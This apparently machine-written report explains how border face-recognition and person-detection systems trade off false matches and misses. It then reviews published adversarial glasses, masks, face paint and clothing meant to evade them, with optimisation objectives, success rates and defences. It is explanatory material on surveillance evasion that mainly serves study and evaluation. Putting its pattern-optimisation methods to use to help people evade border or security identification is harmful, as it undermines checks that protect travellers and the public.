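# Adversarial clothing, facial recognition and anomaly detection at borders: evasion, false alarms and the trade-off between errors

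## How border systems recognise people, and the two ways they can be wrong

Adversarial clothing carries a pattern computed to cause errors in image-recognition software. Researchers have made such patterns for T-shirts, glasses and face masks. Some stop the software from detecting a person at all, and others make it mistake one face for another. This matters at borders because agencies now use machines for much of their visual checking. Automated gates compare travellers with their passport photos, live cameras search passing faces for wanted people, and scanners flag unusual bodies and bags.

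All of these systems make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. A gate sometimes refuses a passport's rightful owner or opens for the wrong person. The operator can make either error rarer by changing a single number, but this makes the other error more common. Adversarial patterns work against that same number from outside the system, so this report first explains how the systems normally work.

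### From a face to a decision

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), a study of home-made disguises, breaks face recognition into four steps. The first is face detection, in which software draws a box around each face it finds in the image. Bad light, an unusual expression or something covering part of the face can make this step fail, and then the later steps have nothing to work on. The second is alignment, in which the software locates the eyes, nose and mouth and adjusts the picture so that they sit in standard positions.

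In the third step, a neural network turns the aligned face into a template, a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Developers train the network on many photos of many people until photos of the same person produce templates that are close together and photos of different people produce templates that are far apart. They don't choose what each number represents. Petrelli and colleagues describe the template as "unique for every person", which is a slight overstatement, because one person's template varies from photo to photo and two people who look alike can have nearly identical templates. Most of the errors below come from one of these two facts.

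The last step is comparison. The software takes two templates and computes a similarity score, a number that expresses how alike the two faces are. One common method treats the templates as arrows *a* and *b* in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The system declares a match if the score exceeds a fixed value called the threshold. The scoring scale varies between algorithms. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a slide by Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows a threshold of 3.0 on a different scale. A threshold therefore means very little until someone has measured its error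 rates for that algorithm, on photos like those it will process.

Real installations have more steps than these four. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring such systems, places two checks before the comparison. One rejects photos of poor quality, and the other looks for fakes. Sometimes the system gets no usable face at all, which the standard counts separately as a failure to acquire. The separate count matters when reading published figures, because the usual error rates for comparison leave these failures out. For a gate that allows one attempt, ISO/IEC gives the share of rightful travellers refused as

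FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

where FTAR is the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR is the rate at which the comparison itself goes wrong. If the camera fails on 2% of travellers and the comparison on 1% of the rest, the gate refuses almost 3%, although its maker can truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%.

### One photo or a long list

A passport gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison. It compares a traveller's live face with the passport photo to check whether they are the person they claim to be. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own photo that the system rejects. A false non-match makes an innocent traveller wait for an officer and perhaps miss a connection. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. A false match lets an impostor in, which harms the country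 that relied on the check and possibly the passport's rightful holder.

In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares a person's face with those of many people on a list, without the person claiming an identity. When police or border officers use it to find wanted people, the list is called a watchlist. The false alert rate, also called the false positive identification rate, is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. Innocent travellers bear this error too, but here an officer stops them as suspects. The miss rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system fails to flag. A miss lets a wanted person walk past.

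The length of the list matters a good deal. Each passing face gets a fresh chance of a false match with every entry, and if those chances were independent, a list of N people would give

false alert rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which would be respectable at a gate, the formula gives a false alert rate of about 1% for a list of 1,000 people and about 9.5% for a list of 10,000. ISO/IEC treats the formula as only a first approximation because errors cluster on certain faces. Some search algorithms adjust their scores based on the rest of the list, in which case a longer list produces more misses instead of more false alerts.

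NIST has measured something close to that second effect. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated aircraft boarding with real photos from US border crossings. They set the threshold so that only 1 in 3,333 searches for people not on the list would return a match, and kept that rate fixed as the list grew. One of the strongest algorithms failed to match 0.15% of travellers when the list held 420 people and 0.49% when it held 42,000.

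Boarding gates of this kind don't fit neatly into the usual division between one-to-one and one-to-many systems. They search a list, but it contains only the passengers the airline expects. Grother and colleagues call this positive identification, because the person should be in the database, and contrast it with negative identification, where the person is presumed not to be. Their example of negative identification is a casino looking out for compulsive gamblers, and a watchlist works the same way. If a boarding gate fails to match a passenger, the passenger just shows a boarding pass to an airline employee. If the passenger is a visa holder, though, the authorities may later ask whether that person ever left the country.

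A system that searches among expected passengers can also match a passenger to the photo of someone else on the same flight, a mistake that a passport gate cannot make. The passenger may then board under that person's name, and the system may refuse the right person when they arrive a few minutes later. A member of the NIST team saw such mix-ups during visits to five airports in June 2019, and also saw the system photograph airline staff standing near the gate and match them to a passenger.

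The two errors tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its ongoing tests, attributes false negatives largely to poor photographs, caused by too little light on a dark-skinned face, too much on a fair one, or a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller. Better cameras and a second attempt can prevent many of these errors. False positives occur even with excellent photos, because the two faces are similar. ISO/IEC notes that they are more common among relatives, and sometimes much more common between people born in the same country than between people from distant ones. A laboratory test that pairs faces at random from all over the world may therefore understate the false positive rate of a system used mainly on flights from one region.

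Two other kinds of system work at borders without identifying anyone. A person detector is a model that draws a box around each human figure in an image, and a camera on a fence can use one to alert guards. A miss lets someone cross unseen, while a false alarm sends a patrol to check something harmless, such as a bush. Anomaly detection flags whatever differs enough from a learned model of what is normal, for instance in an X-ray image of a suitcase. Its false alarms lead to searches of innocent travellers, and its misses let weapons or drugs through. Both kinds of system usually compare a score with a threshold, so the same trade-off between errors applies.

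### Moving the threshold

The scores in the following table are invented. Five travellers at a gate present their own passports, and five others each present someone else's.

| Invented case | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, own passport | 0.93 | opens | opens | opens |
| B, own passport | 0.88 | opens | opens | opens |
| C, own passport | 0.81 | opens | opens | opens |
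| D, own passport, badly lit | 0.72 | opens | opens | **refuses** |
| E, own passport, nine-year-old photo | 0.58 | opens | **refuses** | **refuses** |
| F, passport of a sibling | 0.69 | **opens** | **opens** | refuses |
| G, passport of a stranger | 0.54 | **opens** | refuses | refuses |
| H, passport of a stranger | 0.41 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| I, passport of a stranger | 0.33 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
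| J, passport of a stranger | 0.20 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| False non-match rate | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| False match rate | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Errors are in bold. No threshold gets all ten right, because E scores lower with the right passport than F does with the wrong one. A better algorithm or camera would separate the two groups of scores and reduce both kinds of error. Moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other, and the system's owner chooses where to set it. NIST's teaching slides describe the threshold as a way "to implement a policy".

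Now let the same scores come from a camera that searches for wanted people. A to E are on the watchlist, and F to J are innocent passers-by with the score of their nearest lookalike on it. At 0.50 the police stop F and G for nothing. At 0.75 they leave every innocent person alone, but D and E get away. So a strict threshold, which makes life harder for innocent travellers at a passport gate, protects them in front of a watchlist camera. Discussions of whether a border should be "stricter" about faces often skip this, and it is easy to end up arguing for the opposite of what one wants. (How many of the alerts are false depends also on the base rate, the share of all travellers who really are the people sought.)

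A single error rate is therefore of very little use for judging a system, since a system that refuses everyone has a false match rate of zero. For this reason, ISO/IEC requires testers to report the false non-match rate together with the false match rate at the same threshold, and it discourages single-figure summaries such as the equal error rate, the point at which the two are equal. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million in a NIST test on border photos. The algorithm ranked 112th in that category, so the leading ones do better.

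### Impostors and concealers

The figures so far describe people who behave normally. Testers usually measure the false match rate by comparing photos of people who are not trying to look like anyone else, and the 2021 ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate attempts to subvert the system. A false match rate of one in a million therefore does not measure how often a person in a good mask would be matched to someone else.

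Another family of standards, ISO/IEC 30107, covers deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the biometric camera or sensor "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The definition requires intent, so someone who wears a loud jumper because they like it is not making an attack, even if the jumper causes an error. Presentation attack detection, the software or hardware that tries to tell a real face from a print, a mask or another artefact, cannot detect intent, as ISO/IEC notes. It judges by appearance and behaviour, so it also makes both kinds of error, accepting some fakes and rejecting some real faces.

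The same standard separates two kinds of attacker. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as somebody else, and a concealer wants it not to recognise them as anybody it knows. The corresponding aims are impersonation and concealment. (Computer scientists often add "dodging", which Petrelli and colleagues use for being taken for just anyone else. In front of a watchlist that comes to much the same as concealment, unless the anyone else is wanted too.)

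An impostor has a harder job than a concealer. The testing part of the series, published in its Czech edition as ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), explains that an impostor typically has to get past the detection of fakes, pass the quality checks and match the right template, whereas a concealer does not need to match anything. Concealment is almost useless at a passport gate, because a face that fails to match leaves the gate shut and brings an officer. With a watchlist, the concealer's aim is to avoid a match, because the system does nothing when it finds none. Even there, a crude disguise can backfire. If the software detects a face but cannot extract any features from it, the system may take another picture or call for a manual check.

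Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and concealment easier, as the invented table shows. At a threshold of 0.60, G needs a disguise that adds a little over 0.06 to the score to pass as the passport's owner. At 0.75, the disguise must add more than 0.21. A wanted person with A's score of 0.93 must instead lower it to avoid a match, by 0.33 at the lower threshold but only 0.18 at the higher one.

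Relying on a strict threshold alone to stop impostors, however, can mean rejecting many honest users. In an ISO/IEC illustration, a threshold that stops every attack also rejects 65% of honest users, while one that rejects only 1% of honest users lets 41% of attacks through. These figures come from an explanatory chart, not an actual border, but they show why designers add a separate check for fakes. Grother and colleagues warn that this check often increases false negatives, and ISO/IEC notes that a border control system under an officer's strong and constant control does not necessarily need the check.

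An adversarial pattern is one means of carrying out a presentation attack. Unlike an ordinary disguise, it has colours and shapes that a computer works out from the behaviour of a recognition model, and a human onlooker may see only an odd print. In a white-box attack, researchers with full access to the model adjust the pattern step by step to move the score in the direction they want. An attacker at a border will rarely have that access, so the measure that matters there is transfer, the pattern's success on models it was not computed for. Petrelli and colleagues also separate physical attacks, which change a person's appearance before the camera takes the picture, from digital ones, which alter the image file afterwards. A traveller can use only the physical kind, and a pattern that works in a file can easily fail once it is printed and worn by someone who is walking.

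Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test images in which the attack achieves its aim. The definition varies from paper to paper, and an average over many artefacts can mislead. ISO/IEC recommends quoting the result for the most successful type of artefact within the attacker's means, because a sensible attacker would choose that one. In a formal security evaluation, a product fails if a single attack works repeatedly.

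### What zero errors can prove

Experiments with gates, garments and masks are often small, and some report that an attack never worked, or that a system never raised a false alarm. There is a simple way to judge how much such a zero is worth. Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no error in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

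p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: zero errors in n independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a talk by a NIST statistician, applies it to an algorithm that made no false match in 1,000 comparisons of different people. Its real false match rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the tester would need at least 3,000 comparisons without a single error.

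The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards. Below that, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit, but for ten trials Iyer still gets 26%. So if a gate turns away all ten people who try it in masks, the masks might still work about one time in four.

The most common weakness of small experiments is that their trials are not independent. If one person walks through a gate 50 times in the same shirt, those are not 50 independent trials, because any peculiarity of the face, the shirt or that day's light affects all of them. Under ISO/IEC's strict rule, n independent comparisons between different people require 2n people, so Iyer's 3,000 comparisons would require 6,000 volunteers. Hardly anyone recruits that many, so testers reuse the same faces in many pairings and accept a wider margin of uncertainty than the number of trials alone suggests.

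## Printed glasses and masks that mislead face recognition

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) describe in *Accessorize to a Crime* how three of them wore glasses with a computed pattern printed on the frames. A neural network that had learned to recognise all three mistook them for other people in the great majority of photos. A printed adversarial pattern can therefore work when worn on a real face in front of a camera. The experiment leaves open whether one would work at a border, because the team had trained the network themselves and knew everything about it. Later researchers have tried similar patterns on software they knew less about, with mixed results.

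### How a computer finds the pattern

The computer starts from photos of the wearer and can recolour only a fixed region of each photo, the part that the accessory covers. The 2016 glasses covered about 6% of the face image.

The frames begin in one plain colour. For every pixel of the frames, the computer calculates whether a little more red, green or blue would raise or lower the similarity score. It then shifts all the pixels slightly to move the score in the direction the attacker wants, and repeats the process up to a few hundred times. Developers use the same procedure, gradient descent, to train neural networks, but in training it adjusts the network instead of the picture. The calculation needs the network's internal values, which makes this a white-box attack.

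For a wearer who wants concealment, the quantity to make as small as possible is roughly

average of score(wearer with pattern, wearer's reference photo) + a × abruptness + b × unprintability

For impersonation, the first term becomes the average of −score(wearer with pattern, target's reference photo), so lowering it moves the wearer's template towards the target's. The constants a and b weight the two penalties.

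The average covers many photos of the wearer, ideally in varied poses and light, with the accessory shifted a little each time, because a pattern that fits one photo may fail on the next. The abruptness term adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras don't capture sharp jumps accurately. The unprintability term is high for colours that a printer cannot make. Sharif and colleagues calculated it by multiplying together a pixel's distances from 30 printable colours, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them.

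The attack depends on these penalties. When the team let the computer alter the whole face in a digital file, it fooled the network every time by changing each pixel by an average of 1.7 units of colour, which nobody would notice. Printing and scanning a pattern changed each pixel by an average of 22.9 units, which would hide such a subtle pattern. A wearable pattern therefore has to be much stronger, so people can see it.

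The formula above describes an attack on systems that compare templates, as passport gates and watchlists do. The networks of 2016 instead calculated the probability that a photo showed each person in a fixed set. The team's attack followed the same principle, but it lowered the wearer's probability or raised the target's instead of changing a score between two templates.

### Three wearers

The wearers were the study's first three authors. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly, while the team took 30 to 50 photos per session. One network could recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the patterned glasses, both recognised all three wearers in every photo. The table gives the share of photos in which each attack worked.

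| Wearer | People the network knew | Concealment | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | a male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
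| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The younger man's first pair of glasses for concealment failed completely against the ten-person network. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the team suspects the network had learned to associate glasses with him. The figures in his first row come from a larger pair that covered 10% of the image.

The last column counts an impersonation as successful only if the network gave the target a probability of at least 0.85 or 0.90. At these thresholds, the network still accepted about 92% of genuine photos, but two of the six impersonations failed in every photo. An average over the six would hide these failures, which matter a lot at a passport gate because an impostor has to match the face in the passport and cannot switch to an easier target.

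The team also attacked Face++, a commercial online service, and all four impersonations they tried succeeded. They tested these patterns only in edited image files, never on printed glasses, and the service matched each image against just ten people.

In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network to generate patterns for glasses that resemble real designs while still fooling the recogniser. The three wearers again came from the team, this time against four networks. On average, the networks misidentified the wearer in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method in the same test. Impersonation succeeded in 68% of frames on average, but that figure leaves out abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, the team picked another target at random, and it tried 22 targets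 to get the twelve results it reported. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average is about 37%.

Petrelli and colleagues object that experiments of this kind keep people in fixed positions under perfect light. The objection applies to the 2016 study, but slightly less to the follow-up, which varied the light from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Concealment still worked in 96% of frames, but only because the team had included changes of light in its calculation. Without that step, one wearer's success rate fell from 88% to 40%. With one of the two network designs, turning the head by 10 degrees also roughly halved the odds of success.

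The glasses also have to look real to people. In an online study, 301 participants judged 47% of the new patterns to be real glasses designs, compared with 61% of the genuine ones. However, they saw flat pictures of the frames, whereas a border officer would see them on a face.

### One mask for thirty people

Sharif's team computed each printed pair of glasses for one wearer. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes a single pattern meant to conceal anyone, printed on a fabric face mask like those worn during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team computed the pattern from 500 photos of 100 people, using software that fitted the mask to the three-dimensional shape of each face. They targeted ArcFace, a widely used open-source method that compares templates, so the formula above applies almost unchanged, except that it has no penalty for unprintable colours. In digital tests,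 the average score between a person's masked face and their own reference template fell to about 0.1, from about 0.7 without a mask. A mask computed for one particular person lowered the score by only about another 0.1.

In the physical test, 15 men and 15 women each walked down a corridor towards a security camera seven times, with a different covering each time. The software had reference templates for all of them, computed partly from photos with a digitally added medical mask, which made the attack harder.

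| Covering | Frames in which the software recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask in random colours | 54.8% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The control masks are the best part of the design. Masks printed with random colours had no more effect than plain blue ones, so a loud print alone does not help. Masks printed with a chin and mouth had a considerable effect, and the computed pattern resembles the lower half of a man's face. Part of the pattern's effect may therefore come from showing the software someone else's features, which needs no optimisation. However, the computed pattern still worked far better than the printed faces.

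A security camera records a person in many frames, so Zolfi and colleagues counted someone as identified only if the software recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames. By that rule, the fabric mask concealed 29 of the 30 participants (96.7%). None of the control masks concealed more than five participants.

One identification among 30 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the mask might conceal only 85% of people. Even that assumes independent trials, but all 30 participants wore the same pattern in the same corridor, in front of the same camera. However, the team chose a threshold with a false match rate of 1%, which is very loose for a watchlist. By the formula in the previous section, a list of 1,000 people would produce a false match for practically every face. A real watchlist camera would need a much higher threshold, which would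 help the wearer of any mask, adversarial or not. The test has little bearing on passport gates, where travellers have to uncover their faces.

The same paper offers a defence in which software detects a mask and digitally paints a standard blue one over it before computing the face template. On the corridor footage, this raised recognition from 5.7% of frames to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for people wearing real blue masks. The wearer then has no advantage over other masked travellers. However, an operator would have to expect the attack, and the paper did not test a pattern designed to survive the repainting.

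### Why a pattern works less well on an unknown model

The headline results above come from white-box attacks. A simplified calculation shows why success usually falls on other models. For small changes, the effect of a pattern *r* on the score is approximately

change in score ≈ g · r

where *g* lists how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For a pattern of given strength, the score falls most if *r* points exactly opposite to *g*, and a white-box attacker can arrange that. A second model has its own list of sensitivities, *h*, and on that model the same pattern gives

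change in score ≈ −|h| × |r| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between *g* and *h*. If the two models are equally sensitive overall and cos θ is 0.3, the second score falls by only three-tenths as much. Wearable patterns are not small changes, so the formula is only a sketch. But it suggests that transfer depends on how similar the two models are, and experiments mostly agree. Tests of five systems with *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating the robustness of face recognition, found that an attacker without access to the target gains much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data.

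In the follow-up study, Sharif and colleagues measured transfer by testing whether the video frames that had fooled one network also fooled a network with a different architecture. This happened with 44% to 52% of the frames in one direction and 20% to 28% in the other. They had not designed these glasses to transfer, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

The mask seems to have transferred much more easily. When Zolfi's team ran the corridor footage through other models, the pattern worked about as well as it had on the original. But all of these models used the same basic architecture as the target, ResNet, with different numbers of layers or different training objectives. Even among ResNets, the pattern was less effective on models that differed more from the one it was computed on. In digital tests, a pattern computed on a 100-layer network lowered the average score to 0.17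 on a 50-layer version but only to 0.28 on an 18-layer one.

An attacker can also compute a pattern against several models at once and hope that the unknown one resembles them.

### Newer software and a commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) came close to retesting the mask on a commercial product. They used an off-the-shelf face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Zolfi's method succeeded in 28% of trials, and two other earlier methods in 24%. The best new method, computed against three open-source models together, succeeded in 56%. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition.

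Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths with the pattern on its screen, and nobody wore a printed mask. The fall from 97% to 28% therefore reflects two changes, an unknown model and a much smaller, hand-held patch, so it can't be attributed to transfer alone. The measures also differ, since Zolfi's figure is a percentage of people and this one is a percentage of trials. Each percentage in the phone test comes from 125 trials, which are far from independent because they involved only five faces. The researchers expected a bright screen to make the penalty for abrupt changes less important, but on the real camera the version that kept the penalty did better, by 56% to 48%.

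A printed forehead patch had a higher success rate. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed the patch without access to a model's internals. They submitted thousands of trial patterns to ArcFace and kept those that lowered the score. Ten people then wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and the database. FaceNet, an older model that wasn't used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

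An attack that works better on another model than on the one it was designed for is suspicious, and the paper's digital controls suggest an explanation. An unoptimised patch showing a stranger's forehead fooled FaceNet in 68% of cases and ArcFace in 6%. FaceNet apparently performs badly with almost anything on the forehead, so its failures are weak evidence that the computed pattern transfers. Commercial systems were not tested, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The attack's success also depends on how a camera combines its frames. ArcFace still identified the right person in about a third of them, so a watchlist system that needs only one good frame would have many chances to find a match.

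*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) offers the widest comparison, testing face paint on ten models. The paint forms simple stripes and chevrons, computed with the aim of working on any face. When an image generator added the best pattern to existing photos, the models matched people correctly in only 26% of cases on average. The researchers then painted 20 real people, taking 1,120 photos across the whole experiment, and the average with the same pattern was 80%. The two FaceNet models dropped to about half. The three models based on transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%, as did the largest ResNet, which has the same 100-layer design as the model in Zolfi's corridor.

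The photos were sharp and evenly lit, and the team set the thresholds on photos of the same participants without paint, so the task was easy for the software. The paint moved people's scores towards the threshold, but in most cases not far enough to cross it. Several participants could not unlock their phones while wearing it. The team attributes this to a stricter threshold, which is plausible, but they have no measurements for the phones. They also note that covering the face would usually be a simpler way to stay anonymous and a more effective one, a point that applies to all of these patterns.

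Commercial systems are not necessarily safe. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding identity, describes a computed, 3D-printed surface that attackers wear directly on the face. In physical tests, it got past four commercial services for detecting fakes, two phone systems and two access control systems. The survey gives no success rates for these tests. An object of this kind also resembles a theatrical mask more than a pair of glasses, and an officer standing nearby would presumably notice it.

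Later work supports the early finding that a computed pattern can push a face's score in a chosen direction. The very high success rates have not carried over to the strongest recent models, or to the one commercial camera on which anyone retried the mask's method. None of these experiments used a border system, so how well the attacks would work on one is unknown. Wei and colleagues note that the field still lacks standard tests that combine video from several angles, checks for fakes and changes of threshold, all of which a border system involves.

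### Why a patterned shirt is different

Every pattern in this section has to sit on the face or right in front of it, because the software crops the image to the face before it computes a template. The crop removes most or all of the wearer's clothing, and a pattern on the chest doesn't alter the pixels of the face, so the template hardly changes. At most, a patterned shirt could interfere with the earlier step of face detection by giving the software something else to find.

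Even specialists confuse concealment with impersonation. Petrelli and colleagues list Zolfi's mask and a 2020 adversarial T-shirt among patterns made to impersonate a specific person. The mask was for concealment. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* that the T-shirt was an attack on a person detector, which detects people but does not identify them. Their own paper studies shirts printed with a portrait, which leave the wearer's face unaltered and show the camera a second face.

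## Clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors

Clothing makes up most of what a camera records of a person, so a shirt is a good place for a pattern meant to defeat a person detector. In published tests, people wearing patterns computed against a known detector went undetected by it in well over half of the images. Against other detectors, the patterns' success ranged from almost total to almost none. None of these tests used a border camera.

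### Boxes and confidence values

A person detector turns an image into a list of boxes, each with a label, such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The initial list has far more boxes than there are people in the image, so the software drops every box below a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and keeps only one from each group of near-duplicates. The system's owner can change this threshold.

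To hide someone, a pattern has to push every box around that person below the threshold, because a single leftover box gives the wearer away. The usual method dates from 2019, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, recount. The computer makes the following quantity as small as it can:

average over many images of (highest person confidence in the image) + a × abruptness

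It does this by gradient descent, as with the printed glasses, and uses the same abruptness penalty. Only the first term is new, and it takes the highest confidence in each image so that the computer has to work on whichever box the detector is still most confident about.

Testers also need a rule for when a box counts as having found the person. They compare it with the correct box:

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that at least one of them covers

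Most papers count the wearer as detected only if the detector's box and the box marking the whole person overlap by at least 0.5. If the detector draws a box around only the wearer's head and shoulders, the overlap is below 0.5 and the wearer counts as hidden, even though a border guard would still get an alert showing the wearer's head.

### Why cloth is harder than a flat print

*Adversarial T-shirt!* by Xu and colleagues (2020) describes an early garment that hid its wearer from the YOLOv2 detector in 57% of cases in physical tests. YOLO is a family of fast open-source detectors that many commercial cameras use in some form, and YOLOv2 is now many versions behind the current one.

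Glasses are stiff and sit in much the same place on every face, whereas cloth creases, stretches and hangs differently on different bodies. A pattern on the chest disappears when the wearer turns round, shrinks to a few pixels at a distance, and looks a different colour in shade or at dusk. Zhang and colleagues point out that most teams working with a single printed patch, including Xu's, measured its success from the front.

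More recent teams dress a simulated three-dimensional person in the pattern and average the results over renderings from many angles and distances, against hundreds of backgrounds. Zhang's team also shifted the pattern at random on the simulated garment, because its position on a sewn garment never matches the simulation exactly. Patterns computed without these shifts were less effective when slightly out of position.

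Adversarial clothing hides its wearer much better when the pattern covers more of the body. Zhang's team found that a defence that had worked against small patches made no difference once they enlarged the patch's sides by half and computed the pattern to counter it. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of coverage in tests of a camouflage print assembled from small computed tiles. In rendered images, a well-known patch from 2019 hid people from the detector YOLOv5 12.6% of the time, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. When the same patch was repeated over the whole outfit, the rate rose to 62.1%. Two other older patterns reached about 97% when repeated, against 97.5% for the tiles. The tiles therefore add little to the success that repeating an older pattern can bring, but they have the advantage of looking like ordinary camouflage.

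The clothing hides its wearer less well at greater distances, but part of this effect is easy to misread. The next table uses results from rendered images in the same paper. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of people detected in random camouflage whom the computed pattern hides.

| Distance | Missed in random camouflage | Missed in tile camouflage | Hidden by the computed pattern |
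|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 16.8% | 95.9% | 95% |
| 4.5 m | 24.0% | 94.4% | 93% |
| 6.0 m | 30.1% | 93.0% | 90% |
| 7.5 m | 30.1% | 71.8% | 60% |
| 9.0 m | 32.2% | 60.8% | 42% |

The paper's success rate at 9 metres is still 60.8%, but the detector misses about a third of people even in random camouflage. Metres are also a poor unit here because the team shrank every image to 416 by 416 pixels, so a wearer 9 metres away covered only a small part of it. A camera with a zoom lens could capture someone half a kilometre away with as many pixels.

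Viewing angle complicates the success rates in the same way. A person seen from the side is narrow, and this detector often missed them whatever they wore. In these renderings, an older camouflage pattern had a success rate of 77.0% from the side, but random camouflage had 49.3%.

### One outfit against nine defences

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect detectors. Some programs first clean the image by blurring or painting over regions with suspiciously dense detail. Others cap unusually strong signals inside the network. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images. Another method surrounds each image with a computed frame that counteracts the pattern.

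Zhang's team tested nine such defences on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015. They printed one pattern computed against the undefended detector and another computed against three versions together: undefended, adversarially trained, and with a cap on strong signals. Two people wore shirts and trousers made from these patterns and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed them.

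| Defence | Pattern computed on the undefended detector | Pattern computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Filtering by density of detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing of sharp detail | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Computed frame | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Repainting of dense regions | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Search for odd signals, then a cap | 92.2% | 94.5% |
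| Cap on strong signals | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Two programs trained to find patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The results in the first column are better for defenders than the paper's title suggests. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 96.1% to 5.5% when the attackers had not prepared for it, but the rate rose to 64.8% when they had. This kind of defence is therefore most useful while nobody outside knows about it. It still has some value, although secrecy is an uncomfortable basis for a security system.

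The two programs trained to find patches did not change the result for either pattern, because an outfit is larger than the patches they were trained on. Even if they had found the pattern, painting over it would have covered most of the person.

One of these two programs also makes detection worse when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each version detected rendered people in random, harmless patterns, using average precision, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed people and false boxes. The undefended detector scored 88.5, but only 48.5 with that program in front of it. A fence camera with this protection would miss many people who were merely wearing loud clothes. The detector with adversarial training scored 93.7, slightly higher than the undefended one.

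The worn test is small. Every percentage in it is a multiple of 1/128, so it probably rests on 128 frames, 64 for each wearer. Frames from a single turn of a single person are far from independent, and both wearers were between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. The worn clothes also faced only Faster R-CNN, with and without its defences, so "nine defended models" means one detector in nine sets of armour. (The team attacked a second detector, FCOS, in rendered images.)

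Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, with little of the pattern in view. From the front, the second outfit had a success rate above 80% against every defence. Its success rate fell with distance against most defences but never dropped below 20%.

Results on rendered images did not reliably predict results with worn clothing. The program that repaints dense regions ranked first against the second pattern in rendered images but fifth with real cloth.

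### Clothes for thermal cameras

Printing a pattern on a shirt changes its colour but barely affects the wearer's body heat, so a thermal camera would record the wearer much as it would someone in ordinary clothes. This matters outdoors, where operators want to detect people at night.

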